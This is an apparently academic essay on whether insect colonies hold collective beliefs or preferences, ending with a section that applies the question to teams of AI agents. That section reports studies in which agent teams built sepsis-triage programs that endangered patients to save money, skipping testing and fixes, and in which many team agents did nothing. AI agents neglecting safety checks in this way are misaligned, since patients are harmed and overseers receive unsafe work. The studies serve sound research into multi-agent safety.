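On the summative reading, a claim about a group sums up claims about its members. This works well for some claims about colonies. For example, "the colony accepts nest A" can mean that many of its scouts accept A. But it does not work for "the colony judges A better than B" in the experiment with automatic doors, where no ant had been inside both nests before the quorum, so there were no matching judgements by members to sum up.

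A defender could make the weaker claim that "the colony ranks A above B" means that more ants accept A than accept B, which is still a fact about ants. But this gives up the idea that a group has an attitude because its members have the same one. The remaining claim is that facts about the members and their interactions determine the facts about the colony, and believers in group minds can agree with that. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, says that his book with Pettit gives group agency "'individualistic' foundations".

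Averaging individual ratings can produce a ranking that no member of the group holds. Suppose diners on a restaurant website have given one restaurant an average rating of 4.6 and another 3.9, and none of them has eaten at both. The averages rank the first restaurant higher, but no diner has to believe that it is better, and we have no reason to say that the website believes it.

In *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, Ludwig makes a more general argument of this sort. When we say that a group solved a problem, he argues, we need only mean that several agents together brought about the solution, not that the group was a further agent. This holds even if no member could have solved the problem alone. One of his cases is the network of paths that people wear into a lawn between university buildings. Each walker balances the shortest route against the ease of following a worn one.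 Under the right conditions, the paths come close to the shortest network that connects all the buildings. Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem, and none of the walkers was trying to solve it. Other philosophers had presented this as thinking by the group. Ludwig replies that a pattern can emerge from many interacting parts without being a thought, as waves do in water.

He also insists that a real mental state must be about something in its own right. The words in a diary are about last summer only because people use them that way, and a dry lawn is "thirsty" only as a manner of speaking. No user gives a colony's support for a nest its meaning, but saying that the support is about the nest could still be only a manner of speaking, as with the lawn. Colonies differ from the lawn, though, in that natural selection has probably shaped how ants recruit. Colonies that chose bad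 nests left fewer descendants, whereas nothing similar made the walkers good at saving path.

Ludwig's argument defeats the most direct argument for colony beliefs, which infers "the colony knew" from "the colony found the better nest and no ant knew which was better". To explain the result, we need a colony-level process that turns the ants' separate judgements into one move. Under the threshold rule, the colony can simply move to whichever nest reaches a quorum first, without anything registering that one nest is better than the other.

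The case for preference-like states in colonies is stronger than the case for belief-like ones, because a preference-like state need only rank outcomes and steer behaviour towards those ranked higher. A colony that moves to the dark nest in varied circumstances does both, and no ant in the door experiment could do so by comparing the nests, because none had seen both. A belief-like state with the content "A is better than B" would require something in the colony that represents that comparison, is false when B is better, and guides the move because of what it represents.

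### How much the colony adds to its scouts

Colonies differ in how far their choices go beyond their members' abilities. In *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, Theiner distinguishes three ways animals can share the work of solving a problem.

His example of a group that does what no member can is a shoal of golden shiners, small fish that prefer shade. A single shiner is barely better than chance at staying in moving patches of shade, because it cannot detect which way the light is fading. It only swims more slowly where it is dark and stays close to its neighbours. When a few fish at the edge of a shoal enter the shade and slow down, the rest turn towards them, so the shoal follows the shade, and larger shoals do this better.

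Theiner places honeybees in a second category, because a scout assessing a cavity addresses the same question as the swarm's decision. The swarm does well mainly by pooling many rough assessments so that their errors cancel out. The third category is human collaboration, in which people represent a shared goal and each other's roles in achieving it. Theiner thinks it is safe to assume that neither shiners nor bees can do this.

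Theiner gives individual scouts too much credit when he says that each must be able to compare and rank the options. Visscher and Camazine's swarms reached agreement without the few scouts that had visited both boxes. If we separate assessing a site from ranking several, house-hunting insects fall between Theiner's first two categories. A scout can assess one cavity by herself, as his second category requires, but the ranking may come only from the group, as the shoal's sense of direction does in his first.

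Feinerman and Korman arrange the behaviour of social insects along a similar scale. At one end, the group merely amplifies what one member knows. An ant that senses danger releases an alarm chemical, her neighbours respond and release more, and the whole nest is soon alert. Foraging trails involve some checking, since in many species an ant strengthens a trail only if she herself found the food worthwhile. At the other end, the group's achievements come mostly from interactions between insects.

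House-hunting is in the middle of the scale, among cases where a colony combines its members' different perspectives. Feinerman and Korman emphasise that the colony makes no assessment of its own. It could in principle make one, for example by moving all its ants into each nest in turn and measuring the floor area by how crowded they were. Real colonies instead use the quorum to poll their scouts. Feinerman and Korman write that the group "does not create new solutions" but amplifies, averages and refines what its members contribute.

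This supports different answers for beliefs and preferences. If anything in a colony represents a particular cavity as dark or roomy, it is probably a scout, because scouts are the colony's only source of information about the cavity. Polling adds an order among the cavities. Feinerman and Korman's description slightly understates that addition, since polling ants that have each seen only one nest produces a comparison that none of them made.

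### Whether mental words help

Some biologists would prefer to avoid much of this vocabulary. Traniello and Avarguès-Weber (2023), in *Individual and collective cognition in social insects*, trace how insect researchers borrowed terms such as "collective intelligence" and "distributed cognition" from education, politics and computer science. An early account of distributed cognition in people included supervision by a directing authority, which insect colonies do not have. Biologists now seem to use "collective cognition", "collective intelligence" and "colony-level cognition" interchangeably. Traniello and Avarguès-Weber fear that such terms mislead the public and do little to help researchers form testable hypotheses.

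A word's origin is not a strong objection to using it. "Quorum" comes from human assemblies, but it is useful in biology because researchers define it as a number of insects they can count. "Preference" can be useful in the same way if researchers state what would be evidence against a colony having one, as those who tested colonies with decoys did. "Collective intelligence" is harder to defend because researchers can't tell from the phrase alone what to measure.

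Traniello and Avarguès-Weber also suspect that some behaviour described as distributed cognition consists of inborn routines, with no learning or grasp of a goal. That may be true of much that scouts do, but a colony can be more flexible than the rules its members follow. Ants that follow the threshold rule never change their standards, yet their colony can choose a good distant nest over a poor nearby one. If we found that a scout's routine was inborn, we would therefore learn more about the scout than about her colony.

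## What in a colony could carry a belief or a preference

Philosophers distinguish the vehicle that carries information from the information itself, which they call its content. When someone writes "dentist" on Tuesday's page of a diary, the ink is the vehicle, and the content is that there is an appointment that day. If a colony has belief-like or preference-like states, they must have vehicles too, and successfully predicting the colony's behavior does not reveal what those vehicles are. Dances, scents and crowds of scouts all carry information in a colony, but much of it may inform only individual insects rather than the colony as a whole.

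### Huebner's defence of collective minds

In *Distributing cognition*, Huebner (2008) argues that some groups literally have mental states. He thinks a group's inner workings have to be of the right kind for this to be true. He doesn't think successfully predicting the group's behavior can establish it, because people also say that grass seeds fresh from the freezer "think" winter is over.

A common objection is that a group's supposed representations are really those of its members. Huebner replies that a person's representations also depend on simpler ones in parts of the brain, and nobody concludes that the person has none. Members' representations could contribute to a group's representations in the same way.

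But a car's fuel-injection system also combines information from several parts. Its control unit sets the amount of fuel using sensor readings of airflow, throttle position and exhaust oxygen. To exclude such systems, Huebner adopts four conditions for representation from the philosophers John Haugeland and Andy Clark. The system must have internal states that adjust its behaviour to its surroundings in ways that its design does not fully determine. These states must be able to stand in for things that are not affecting the system at the time. They must belong to a larger scheme in which different states correspond systematically to different contents, as positions of a pin on a map correspond to places. Finally, there must be correct and incorrect ways of producing and using them.

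Many groups do not have minds of their own. During the Los Angeles riots of 1992, anger spread from person to person, and Huebner thinks the crowd grew angrier only in the sense that more of its members became angry. When a herd of antelope flees, the animals at the edge have seen the predator and the others run because their neighbours are running. Huebner finds too little specialisation in either group for a state of the whole group to have any effect of its own.

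Honeybee colonies are more specialised, as their handling of nectar shows. A forager returning to the hive must find a receiver bee to take her load. When nectar is plentiful, the search takes longer, and foragers then dance only for the richest flowers. A forager back from a very rich source who still can't find a receiver performs a "tremble dance", which prompts bees inside the hive to start processing nectar and discourages further recruitment. The colony thus matches how fast it collects nectar to how fast it processes it, although no bee measures either rate.

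Huebner still concludes that a honeybee colony's states are "at best minimally cognitive". He argues that its responses follow entirely from its evolved design, and that a dance or a search time stands in for something only while the colony is receiving information about it. He compares such states to the activity of neurons that indicate which way a rat's head is facing. This activity helps to explain the rat's behaviour, but it is not a belief.

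Scouts start piping before their dances agree, and swarms sometimes take off divided, contrary to his claim that a swarm moves only when there is complete consensus on one site. The correction slightly weakens the case for a collective judgement, because scouts can sense a crowd at their own site without detecting any agreement across the swarm.

On the other hand, Huebner may underestimate how well a swarm retains information without fresh input. When rain interrupted the Ithaca swarm's dances, site G kept its lead until the next morning. The scouts' own memories most likely preserved it, though some scouts may have revisited their sites before they danced again. No scout needed to know that G was ahead, because the lead could have consisted simply in how many scouts remembered each site and were ready to dance for it.

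Huebner's later book sets further limits. Blomberg's review of it, also titled *Macrocognition*, lists three reasons to deny that a group has a mind. The group may serve only the aims of a few powerful people, its behaviour may arise from simple rules that its members follow, or its members may have the same kind of ability as the group and process information in ways at least as sophisticated. Huebner also requires that a network of specialised parts jointly produce the group's behaviour.

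The threshold rule is very simple, but that is not a good reason to exclude the ant colonies that follow it, because Huebner himself observes that neurons obey relatively simple rules. It seems fairer to ask whether the rules connect specialised parts. A *Temnothorax* colony has some specialisation, since scouts search and recruit while the majority waits. It is harder for these colonies to meet the requirement that a group do something more sophisticated than its members, because a lone ant can also choose a nest. The best evidence that they meet it is that a colony can handle a choice of eight nests, which seems to overload a single ant.

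### Dances, marks, crowds and standards

A colony choosing a nest contains at least five things that could be vehicles.

| Candidate | What it might represent | How it could go wrong | What responds to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A waggle dance | Where a site is and how good it is | The site has changed since the dancer's last visit | The bees that follow the dance |
| A chemical mark | That nestmates have used a route or rejected a nest | It leads ants to the worse nest | Each ant that smells it |
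| The number of insects at a site | That the site is good enough | A crowd gathers at a poor site | The scouts at that site |
| The distribution of scouts over all the sites | Which site is better | The worse site gets ahead by chance | No single insect |
| The spread of acceptance thresholds | How good a nest has to be | It cannot be false, only unsuitable | No single insect, since each ant uses only her own threshold |

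The waggle dance fits Huebner's condition of a systematic scheme particularly well. Bees can use the same code to report a good site to the north, a poor site to the north or a good site to the south. But a dance informs the bees that follow it, and according to the foraging studies that Huebner reviews, a bee looking for work usually follows only one dancer. The dance is therefore better evidence that individual bees represent sites than that the swarm does.

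Chemical marks also inform insects individually. Cronin (2013), in *Conditional Use of Social and Private Information Guides House-Hunting Ants*, tested ants that use scent trails to choose nests. When two nests were equally good, an existing trail strongly influenced the choice and shortened the move. A trail to a less attractive type of nest had less influence, and it had none when the ants strongly preferred the other type. A trail could therefore lead to the less attractive nest, and the ants checked it against what they found for themselves.

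Whether a quorum can be wrong depends on what it represents. A frog will swallow pellets shot past it as if they were flies. One might say that the frog has mistaken a pellet for a fly, or that it has correctly detected a small moving object. Huebner thinks the frog's detection system is too crude to tell the two apart, so he does not count this as misrepresentation. Similarly, a scout ant that responds to a crowd at a poor nest by carrying nestmates there has made a mistake if the crowd means "good nest", but not if it means only "many nestmates here". Ants probably evolved to respond to crowds because crowds usually gather at good nests, which gives some support to the "good nest" reading.

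The distribution of scouts is the most promising candidate for something in a colony that represents a comparison between sites. But it does so only if the colony responds to the difference between the numbers of scouts at the sites. Suppose 40 ants are at nest A, ten are at nest B, and the quorum is 20. If the number at B rose to 19, the ants at A would go on carrying nestmates as before. They respond to whether there are enough ants at A, and nothing in the colony responds to the difference between the two numbers.

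A swarm differs from an ant colony because of its stop signals. In the equations for commitment to two sites, each dancer receives these signals at a rate proportional to the number of scouts supporting the rival site. With 40 scouts for A and ten for B, a dancer for B would receive them four times as often as a dancer for A. If B's support rose to 19, she would receive them only about twice as often. The relative size of the two groups therefore influences what happens next. This makes a swarm a better candidate than an ant colony for having a state with the content "A is better than B".

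The spread of acceptance thresholds among a colony's ants is a candidate for a preference-like state, since a standard can't be true or false. Robinson and colleagues point out that a single animal with high standards may reject every option in a poor neighbourhood and end up worse off than if it had accepted one. A colony with varied standards can still choose, because some of its ants will accept a poor nest. The spread affects the choice only through individual ants applying their own thresholds, and no ant has access to the spread itself.

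Some philosophers would object that a pattern cannot represent anything unless someone reads it. One of Huebner's examples is a US Navy navigation team that the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins studied in the 1980s. Two sailors measured the directions of landmarks, a third wrote them down, and a fourth, the plotter, drew lines on a chart to find the ship's position. Huebner attributes the resulting representation to the team. Blomberg considers the objection that it belongs to the plotter, who reads the chart and so knows where the ship is.

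No bee in a swarm surveys the support for every site, so the comparison between sites can't be attributed to one well-informed bee. But this also means that no bee understands the comparison. Huebner answers that brains also have no part that understands what their neurons represent. Neurons that respond to vertical lines represent them because of how later stages of processing use the neurons' activity. By that standard, the distribution of scouts can represent the better site if dancing and stop signals use it.

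Blomberg accepts this argument for a modest sense of "represent" that also applies to the part of a brain that recognises faces. The team could represent the ship's position as the plotter does only if the team itself were sensitive to the standards that make a chart right or wrong. Individual scouts recheck their sites, but no experiment has shown a swarm checking whether its scouts are distributed as they should be.

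### What a colony remembers

Like a squirrel that keeps a record of where it buried a nut, colonies of *T. albipennis* can use information that they gathered before they needed it. Psychologists call this latent learning when they find it in rats. Stroeymeyt, Giurfa and Franks (2010), in *Improving Decision Speed, Accuracy and Group Cohesion through Early Information Gathering*, housed colonies in good nests and let them explore an arena of connected dishes for a week before forcing them to move. In some trials, an empty, high-quality nest stood at one end of the arena all week. In others, the researchers added it only when the move began.

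Colonies found and accepted the familiar nest sooner. Their ants crossed the dish leading towards it faster than uninformed ants did, but were no faster in the dish leading to a dead end, so they had learned where the nest was rather than just becoming better explorers. Colonies that had been able to explore both a good nest and a mediocre one later moved faster and favoured the good nest more strongly than uninformed colonies did.

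This information could have been stored in several places. Some ants were usually inside the familiar nest when the move began, which might have given the colony a head start towards a quorum. But the number of ants there was not clearly related to how quickly the colony assessed the nest. With 24 colonies, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

Ants might also have left a scent in the nest. To exclude both explanations, Stroeymeyt and colleagues removed every ant from the familiar nest just before the move and replaced the nest with an identical one that no ant had entered. They used sliding doors to admit only the first ant that found it, until she recruited others. She had no nestmates or scent inside to guide her, yet she waited about 40% less time before carrying than the first ant in an uninformed colony. In six of the 16 informed colonies, she started carrying before any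 other worker had entered.

The memory was therefore in individual ants, and its effect depended on how often they had visited. In an earlier experiment, researchers had recorded every visit to a familiar nest. When no nestmates were present, ants with at least 37 visits had an estimated 89% chance of carrying instead of leading a tandem run. The chance was 23% for ants with 17 to 36 visits, and ants with fewer visits always waited for nestmates before carrying. The frequent visitors were not simply bolder, because at an unfamiliar nest they waited for nestmates as well.

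"The colony remembered the nest" is thus true because some of its ants remembered it, which is less than the simple summative reading requires. These ants influenced the colony strongly because they recruited before a quorum had formed. If the colony's memory consists only of their memories, removing them should make an informed colony as slow as an uninformed one, whereas a memory that depended on the colony's organisation would survive their removal.

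Information about poor nests may be stored partly in the environment. Colonies that have previously encountered a poor nest tend to avoid it when they have to move, and the pheromone that discourages support for poor nests could contribute. Stroeymeyt's doctoral thesis, *Information gathering prior to emigration in house-hunting ants* (2010), concludes that scent and contact with nestmates let uninformed ants use what others have learned. The later experiments found no significant effect of scent on how fast colonies assessed a good nest, so scent may matter more as a warning. A scent mark can remain after the ant that left it has gone, but it affects the colony only through the ants that smell it.

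The thesis also reports that colonies adjust their preferences to the quality of their own nest and of other nests nearby. This adjustment and the extra weight that colonies give to recently useful features are some evidence, at least for ants, against Huebner's view that a colony's responses follow entirely from its design. In both cases, though, the change may be in individual ants.

### Changing the sites midway

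A belief-like state should change when the world changes. In *Flexibility of collective decision making during house hunting in Temnothorax ants* (2015), Sasaki, Colling and colleagues gave colonies of *T. rugatulus* a choice between a better and a worse nest, then swapped the nests' quality. Colonies could switch to the newly better nest if the swap came before the quorum was reached, but they were much less able to do so once the ants had started carrying nestmates.

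The difference came from what individual ants were doing. Ants leading tandem runs kept monitoring the nest, while ants carrying nestmates had stopped assessing it and were more likely to keep recruiting after it got worse.

Before the quorum, the colony's support for a nest is somewhat like a belief, since it follows changes in the nest. Afterwards it is more like a decision already made. A colony that kept reconsidering might end up in two nests, and people also tend to stop comparing houses once they have signed a contract. A colony that continues to move into a spoiled nest is acting on out-of-date information, like the squirrel that digs for the stolen nut.

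A colony can correct its support for a nest site only if scouts notice that the site has changed. This alone does not count against a colony-level state, because a brain also relies on its senses to correct its states. But the colony becomes less able to correct its support when the ants responsible for the move stop inspecting the nest.

### The comparison with a brain

Passino, Seeley and Visscher (2008), in *Swarm cognition in honey bees*, describe several ways in which a swarm is organised like a vertebrate brain. Both are made of interconnected units that process information in parallel and in layers, and both store memories in many places. For example, scouts inspect different cavities at the same time, and each can remember the one she inspected.

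These similarities answer the objection that bees are too simple, or too separate from one another, for a swarm to process information as a single system. Feinerman and Korman make a related point about machines, which can carry out complex computations with very simple logic gates. Neither comparison shows that the information a swarm processes amounts to a belief.

The equations for a swarm's choice resemble those for a monkey deciding which way a cloud of dots is moving, so the swarm and the monkey may choose in a similar way. But the monkey's equations describe populations of neurons inside it, and if anything believes that the dots are moving right, it is the monkey rather than the neurons. An engineer could build two electronic circuits that obey the same equations and connect them to a motor that turns left or right. The device would choose as the neurons do, but it would have no beliefs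 about dots.

One difference between the monkey and the device is that the monkey can use the information in more ways. With training, it could press a lever instead of moving its eyes, or wait before responding. Philosophers use "subdoxastic" for states that carry information but are available only to a narrow process, such as those the visual system uses to calculate an object's distance. The distribution of scouts in a swarm looks more like a subdoxastic state, because its only known use is to select a home.

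Other information in colonies has more than one use. An ant colony in a good nest can keep information about another nest for a week without moving there, then use it as soon as its own nest is destroyed. This resembles how the squirrel can leave a nut when it is full and dig for it when it is hungry. But the information that guides the ants in both situations is in the memories of those that visit the other nest often. In a honeybee hive, the time foragers spend searching for receivers is a colony-level measure that affects both how readily they dance for flowers and whether they tremble, though both effects concern the handling of nectar.

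A narrow range of uses is less of a problem for preference-like states than for belief-like ones. A person who cared only about where to live would still have preferences, so a colony's ranking of nests can be preference-like even if it guides only the move.

In *Macrocognition*, another review of Huebner's book, Wringe doubts that a science of collective minds would discover many interesting general truths, because each group seems to rely on its own mechanisms. House-hunting is a partial exception, because bees and ants choose nest sites in broadly the same way despite using different signals. They could do so whether or not their colonies have beliefs.

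### Whether a colony is one subject

A belief or preference has to belong to someone or something. Colonies often divide between nests, and a divided colony is harder to treat as a single subject than one that moves into one nest. In one of their 2010 experiments, Stroeymeyt and colleagues gave colonies two equally good nests at opposite ends of an arena, and 62 of the 66 emigrations split the colony at first. Among the colonies that already knew one of the nests, a larger share of the colony ended up there. We can call this a preference for the familiar nest, but part of the colony had not followed it.

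Urgency probably contributed to the splits, because the researchers had destroyed the old nests. Stroeymeyt and colleagues mention colonies that could leave a poor but intact nest for any of four identical new ones. These colonies reached near-consensus within a few hours, with an average of about 90% of the colony moving into a single nest.

Divided colonies can also reunite, but they don't always. Researchers split *T. rugatulus* colonies evenly between two nests. When both nests were poor and the queen was absent, 14 of 16 colonies reunited. Only four of 16 did when both nests were mediocre. Ants may have less reason to leave a tolerable nest, or half a colony may find such a nest easier to defend.

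On average, only about three ants did all the carrying in these reunions when the nests differed in quality, and only six when the nests were identical. In two of nine filmed reunions between identical nests, ants carried nestmates in both directions at the same time. This could have continued indefinitely, but carriers often gave up while there were still nestmates to move, so the ants that kept carrying determined the outcome.

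In one reunion between unequal nests, an ant began carrying nestmates from the better nest to the worse one, and three others joined her. About 90 minutes into the move, one of the three suddenly reversed direction. The others stopped, two more ants joined the one that had reversed, and the colony ended up in the better nest. The reversal began with one ant, and there is no evidence that she was responding to a change in the colony as a whole, which weakens the case for saying that the colony changed its mind.

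While a colony is divided, each half can recruit and carry nestmates, so there is as much reason to say it is two subjects as to say it is one. This uncertainty does not prove that colonies have no attitudes. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain in some people with epilepsy, and philosophers still disagree about whether such a person has one mind or two. But colonies divide much more easily than brains, and some *Temnothorax* species regularly live in several nests for part of the year.

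Natural selection can favour colonies that choose good nests, which is another reason to treat a colony as a unit. Huebner notes that even Richard Dawkins, who usually prefers to explain things in terms of smaller units, accepts that honeybee colonies are organised enough for selection to act on them. The biologist David Sloan Wilson argues that selection at several levels can produce the specialisation that a collective mind requires.

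Selection within a colony can work against this unity. Honeybee workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males, so a worker could have sons at the expense of the queen's. Other workers eat most of these eggs. The biologists Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen argued in 2009 that a group is adapted in its own right only if there is no selection within it, either because its members are genetically identical or because something fully suppresses competition among them. The philosopher Samir Okasha, in a 2018 book, treats an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its parts work towards the same end.

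Honeybee colonies come close to Gardner and Grafen's strict standard for unity of purpose but may not meet it, since a few of the workers' eggs survive. The bees' interests coincide more fully when they choose a home, because they all depend on the same queen and will all live in the same cavity. A single ranking of nests can therefore serve the whole colony. But unity of purpose is not enough to give a colony beliefs about those nests, since an oak has it too and has no beliefs.

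## What colonies do and do not show about groups of AI agents

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages. Most recent ones are built around a language model. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on connected tasks. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design in which each agent has a model, a role, a set of tools and a list of the other agents it can contact. Agents cannot see each other's reasoning, so they share information only through messages and shared files.

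Such a team resembles a colony in which most scouts know only one site. If the team produces a program that sends sick patients home to save money, we can ask whether the team prioritized saving money, whether some of its agents did, or whether none of them did.

### When a goal belongs to the system

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) applies the conditions for group agency to both companies and machines. List suggests that a company is a kind of artificial intelligence that runs on people instead of electronics. Coordination alone does not make a group an agent. When workers strike together, for example, the agents are still the individual workers. List would call a group an agent only if we can't explain its behaviour without treating it as one.

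Unlike Dennett, List treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly argues that if it is useful to describe a single AI system as an agent, that is good evidence that it is one. Such evidence is harder to interpret for a team of language models. If each member already has something like beliefs and goals, these may explain what the team does, and Rupert's objection that group states are redundant applies more strongly to the team than to an ant colony.

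*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a more exact test. The test starts with a detailed causal model of a group's members and their goals, then checks whether a simpler model with a single agent still predicts what happens when conditions change. The paper's main example is a common design for learning systems, in which an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" scores them. The actor aims for a high score and the critic aims to predict the reward accurately, so neither aims for the reward itself, but together they behave like a single agent that does.

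A restaurant could work the same way. Suppose the cook makes whatever a taster rates highest, and the taster cares only about correctly predicting how many diners will return. If the diners' tastes change, the ratings change, and so does the menu, so we can predict the menu by supposing that the restaurant wants diners to return.

Anything counts as an agent under this test if we suppose that it is indifferent between all outcomes, so Jørgensen and colleagues call something a non-trivial agent only if the way it acts changes with circumstances. They don't claim that this is all there is to agency, and their test identifies goals without showing whether anything in the group represents the world.

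By this standard, a system's output expresses a goal of the system if that goal still predicts the output when the task or the members change, and does so better than any member's own goal. If one agent writes the final answer from its own judgement, the answer expresses that agent's view. If nine agents vote on whether a program is safe and the system reports the majority, the report sums up their views.

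### Robots that follow the bees' rule

In *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm* (March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues, 2023), researchers programmed robots called Kilobots with the rule from List, Elsholtz and Seeley's model of a swarm. Kilobots are 3.3 centimetres wide, move by vibrating and exchange infrared messages. The team put 35 of them in a circular arena with a radius of 20 centimetres, where they chose between two sites of quality 7 and 10. The sites existed only as numbers in the robots' programs.

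A robot committed to a site wandered around advertising it, and did so for longer if the site was better. An uncommitted robot stood still and received messages from robots within seven centimetres. It then used the model's formula, in which $\lambda$ is the weight on copying, but counted only the advertisers it had detected.

In the harder version of the test, the worse site was twice as easy to discover. Without copying, the model's equations predict that about 48% of the robots will advertise the worse site and 34% the better one. When $\lambda$ is 0.9, they predict 9% for the worse site and 80% for the better one. The robots shifted in the same direction in experiments with five runs at each setting. Without copying, the worse site usually led. When $\lambda$ was 0.6 or more, the better site usually had over twice as many advertisers as the worse one. With strong copying, though, the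 results varied more and agreement was weaker than in a swarm where every robot can detect every other.

The experiment shows that robots that detect only their neighbours can use the bees' rule to pick out the better option. It is weak evidence that the robot swarm had a belief or preference. No robot inspected anything, and nothing acted on the majority, since the robots kept advertising. The researchers also chose the ranking by making advertising time depend on quality. Like the original model, this version of the rule has no cross-inhibition, although other researchers have tested Kilobots with cross-inhibition.

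### A bias that first choices do not reveal

Groups of language models can develop preferences that nobody programmed. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from the same list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of its last five rounds, but its instructions did not mention a larger group.

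The populations nevertheless settled on a single letter, usually within 15 rounds. Any letter would have worked equally well, yet some won more often than others. To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the model Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. Its second choices were also balanced, but by the third it picked M 56% of the time, and M's lead grew in later rounds.

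The imbalance came from how agents responded to failure. An agent that had played M against Q, and then Q against M, picked M next 85% of the time. An agent that had played Q against M, and then M against Q, picked Q next only 45% of the time. So "unbiased" here means unbiased before the first round. A test of a single agent would have found this tendency if it supplied one of these histories, but not if it measured only the agent's first choice.

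The simple summative reading fails for the group's bias towards M, because the agents had no such bias at the start. The bias still depended on a tendency in each agent, much as a colony's choice of a dark nest depends on each ant being more likely to accept a dark nest than a bright one.

After a population had agreed on a letter, Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always played the other one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the agreement ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. All the models are old by the standards of late 2026, every population contained copies of only one model, and results with meaningless letters may not hold for conventions that matter.

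Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the results cannot be distinguished from the effects of training data, which may include descriptions of the naming game, a classic experiment. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that agents still have to adapt to whatever letters the others choose. Training data could well explain why the agents expect to reach agreement, but it is less obvious how it would explain a preference for M that appears only after two failures. The agents' first choices did not reveal this bias, whatever its origin.

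### Measuring whether a group is more than its members

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave groups of ten agents a task in which they do worse if they all act the same way. Each agent guesses a number, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents cannot communicate, and they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the total is five too high and all ten agents lower their guesses by one, it becomes five too low, but if only five agents do so, it is exactly right.

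Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin and a lamp lights only if the coins match. Either coin alone tells you nothing about the lamp, but the two together settle it. One of Riedl's measures for a group is

$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

where $V_t$ is the group's error in round $t$, $X_{k,t}$ is agent $k$'s guess relative to an equal share of the target, and $I$ is how much one quantity tells you about another. If $S$ is positive, the group's present error predicts its next error better than the separate contributions of the individual guesses can account for.

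Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, divided equally between three sets of instructions. The first set contained only the rules, the second also gave each agent a personality, and the third added an instruction to think about what the other agents might do. Taken together, the groups showed synergy under all three sets. But only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the test for synergy at the 5% level, no more than chance would produce, so the results do not show that any particular group was integrated.

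The agents' joint behaviour helped predict the group's next error only when they were instructed to think about one another. Those groups still did not succeed significantly more often than the others. Riedl tested only one task, and warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thought, since it also occurs in very simple systems. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) recommends measures of this kind for anyone who claims that a group of agents is more than the sum of its parts. This is a sensible check, but a system can pass it without having a goal, as the two coins and the lamp would.

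### Why testing one agent is not enough

Srinivasan and colleagues compared single agents with teams of nine copies of the same model, one manager and eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. Treatment cost \$4,000 and discharge \$500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to \$1,000 per patient. These goals conflicted because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 patients, and treating 27 and discharging the rest already costs \$1,445 per patient on average.

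With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview. Its teams scored three points worse than the single agent on safety, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points worse. So how a model behaves on its own, or in a team on one task, does not predict how its team will behave on another task.

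Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients or try to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average, but only four points higher after the researchers adjusted for these three behaviours. The adjustment cannot prove causation, and it explained the news results less well. Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help. The most effective change was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety.

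The sepsis teams' programs behaved as if saving money took priority over saving lives, but neglect explains much of this result, so it does not show that the teams wanted this. Researchers could test whether a team had such a goal by blocking one way of saving money and seeing whether the team found another.

The agents in these teams shared a task, whereas *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person while drawing on a common resource. Across 77 scenarios, it compared teams of such agents with one coordinator acting for everybody. When agents serving different researchers shared a computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could exchange messages achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Many agents in large teams did nothing. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted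 fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

More communication did not always help. In a simulated clinic, Opus 5 teams booked urgent patients more successfully without direct messages than with them, although all the agents could still read shared notes. In group orders and bookings, someone's special request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the agent to act on it. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases with a check that prevented an agent from ordering until it had read its messages, the agents honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when the cases were rerun without the check.

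A coordinator has everyone's information in one place, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having several agents. The teams' disadvantage is also not inevitable, since with better instructions the Opus 5 clinic teams succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for the coordinator. A team's performance, like a swarm's choice, depends on the rules its members follow when they interact, and a test of one agent does not include those rules.

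### Copies, language and conflicting interests

A swarm can rely on rough individual reports because its scouts judge sites independently. Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence*, note that averaging $n$ judgements divides the variance of the error by $n$ if the errors are uncorrelated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

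$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single judgement. With a correlation of 0.1, a hundred agents are about as accurate as nine independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they are about as accurate as two.

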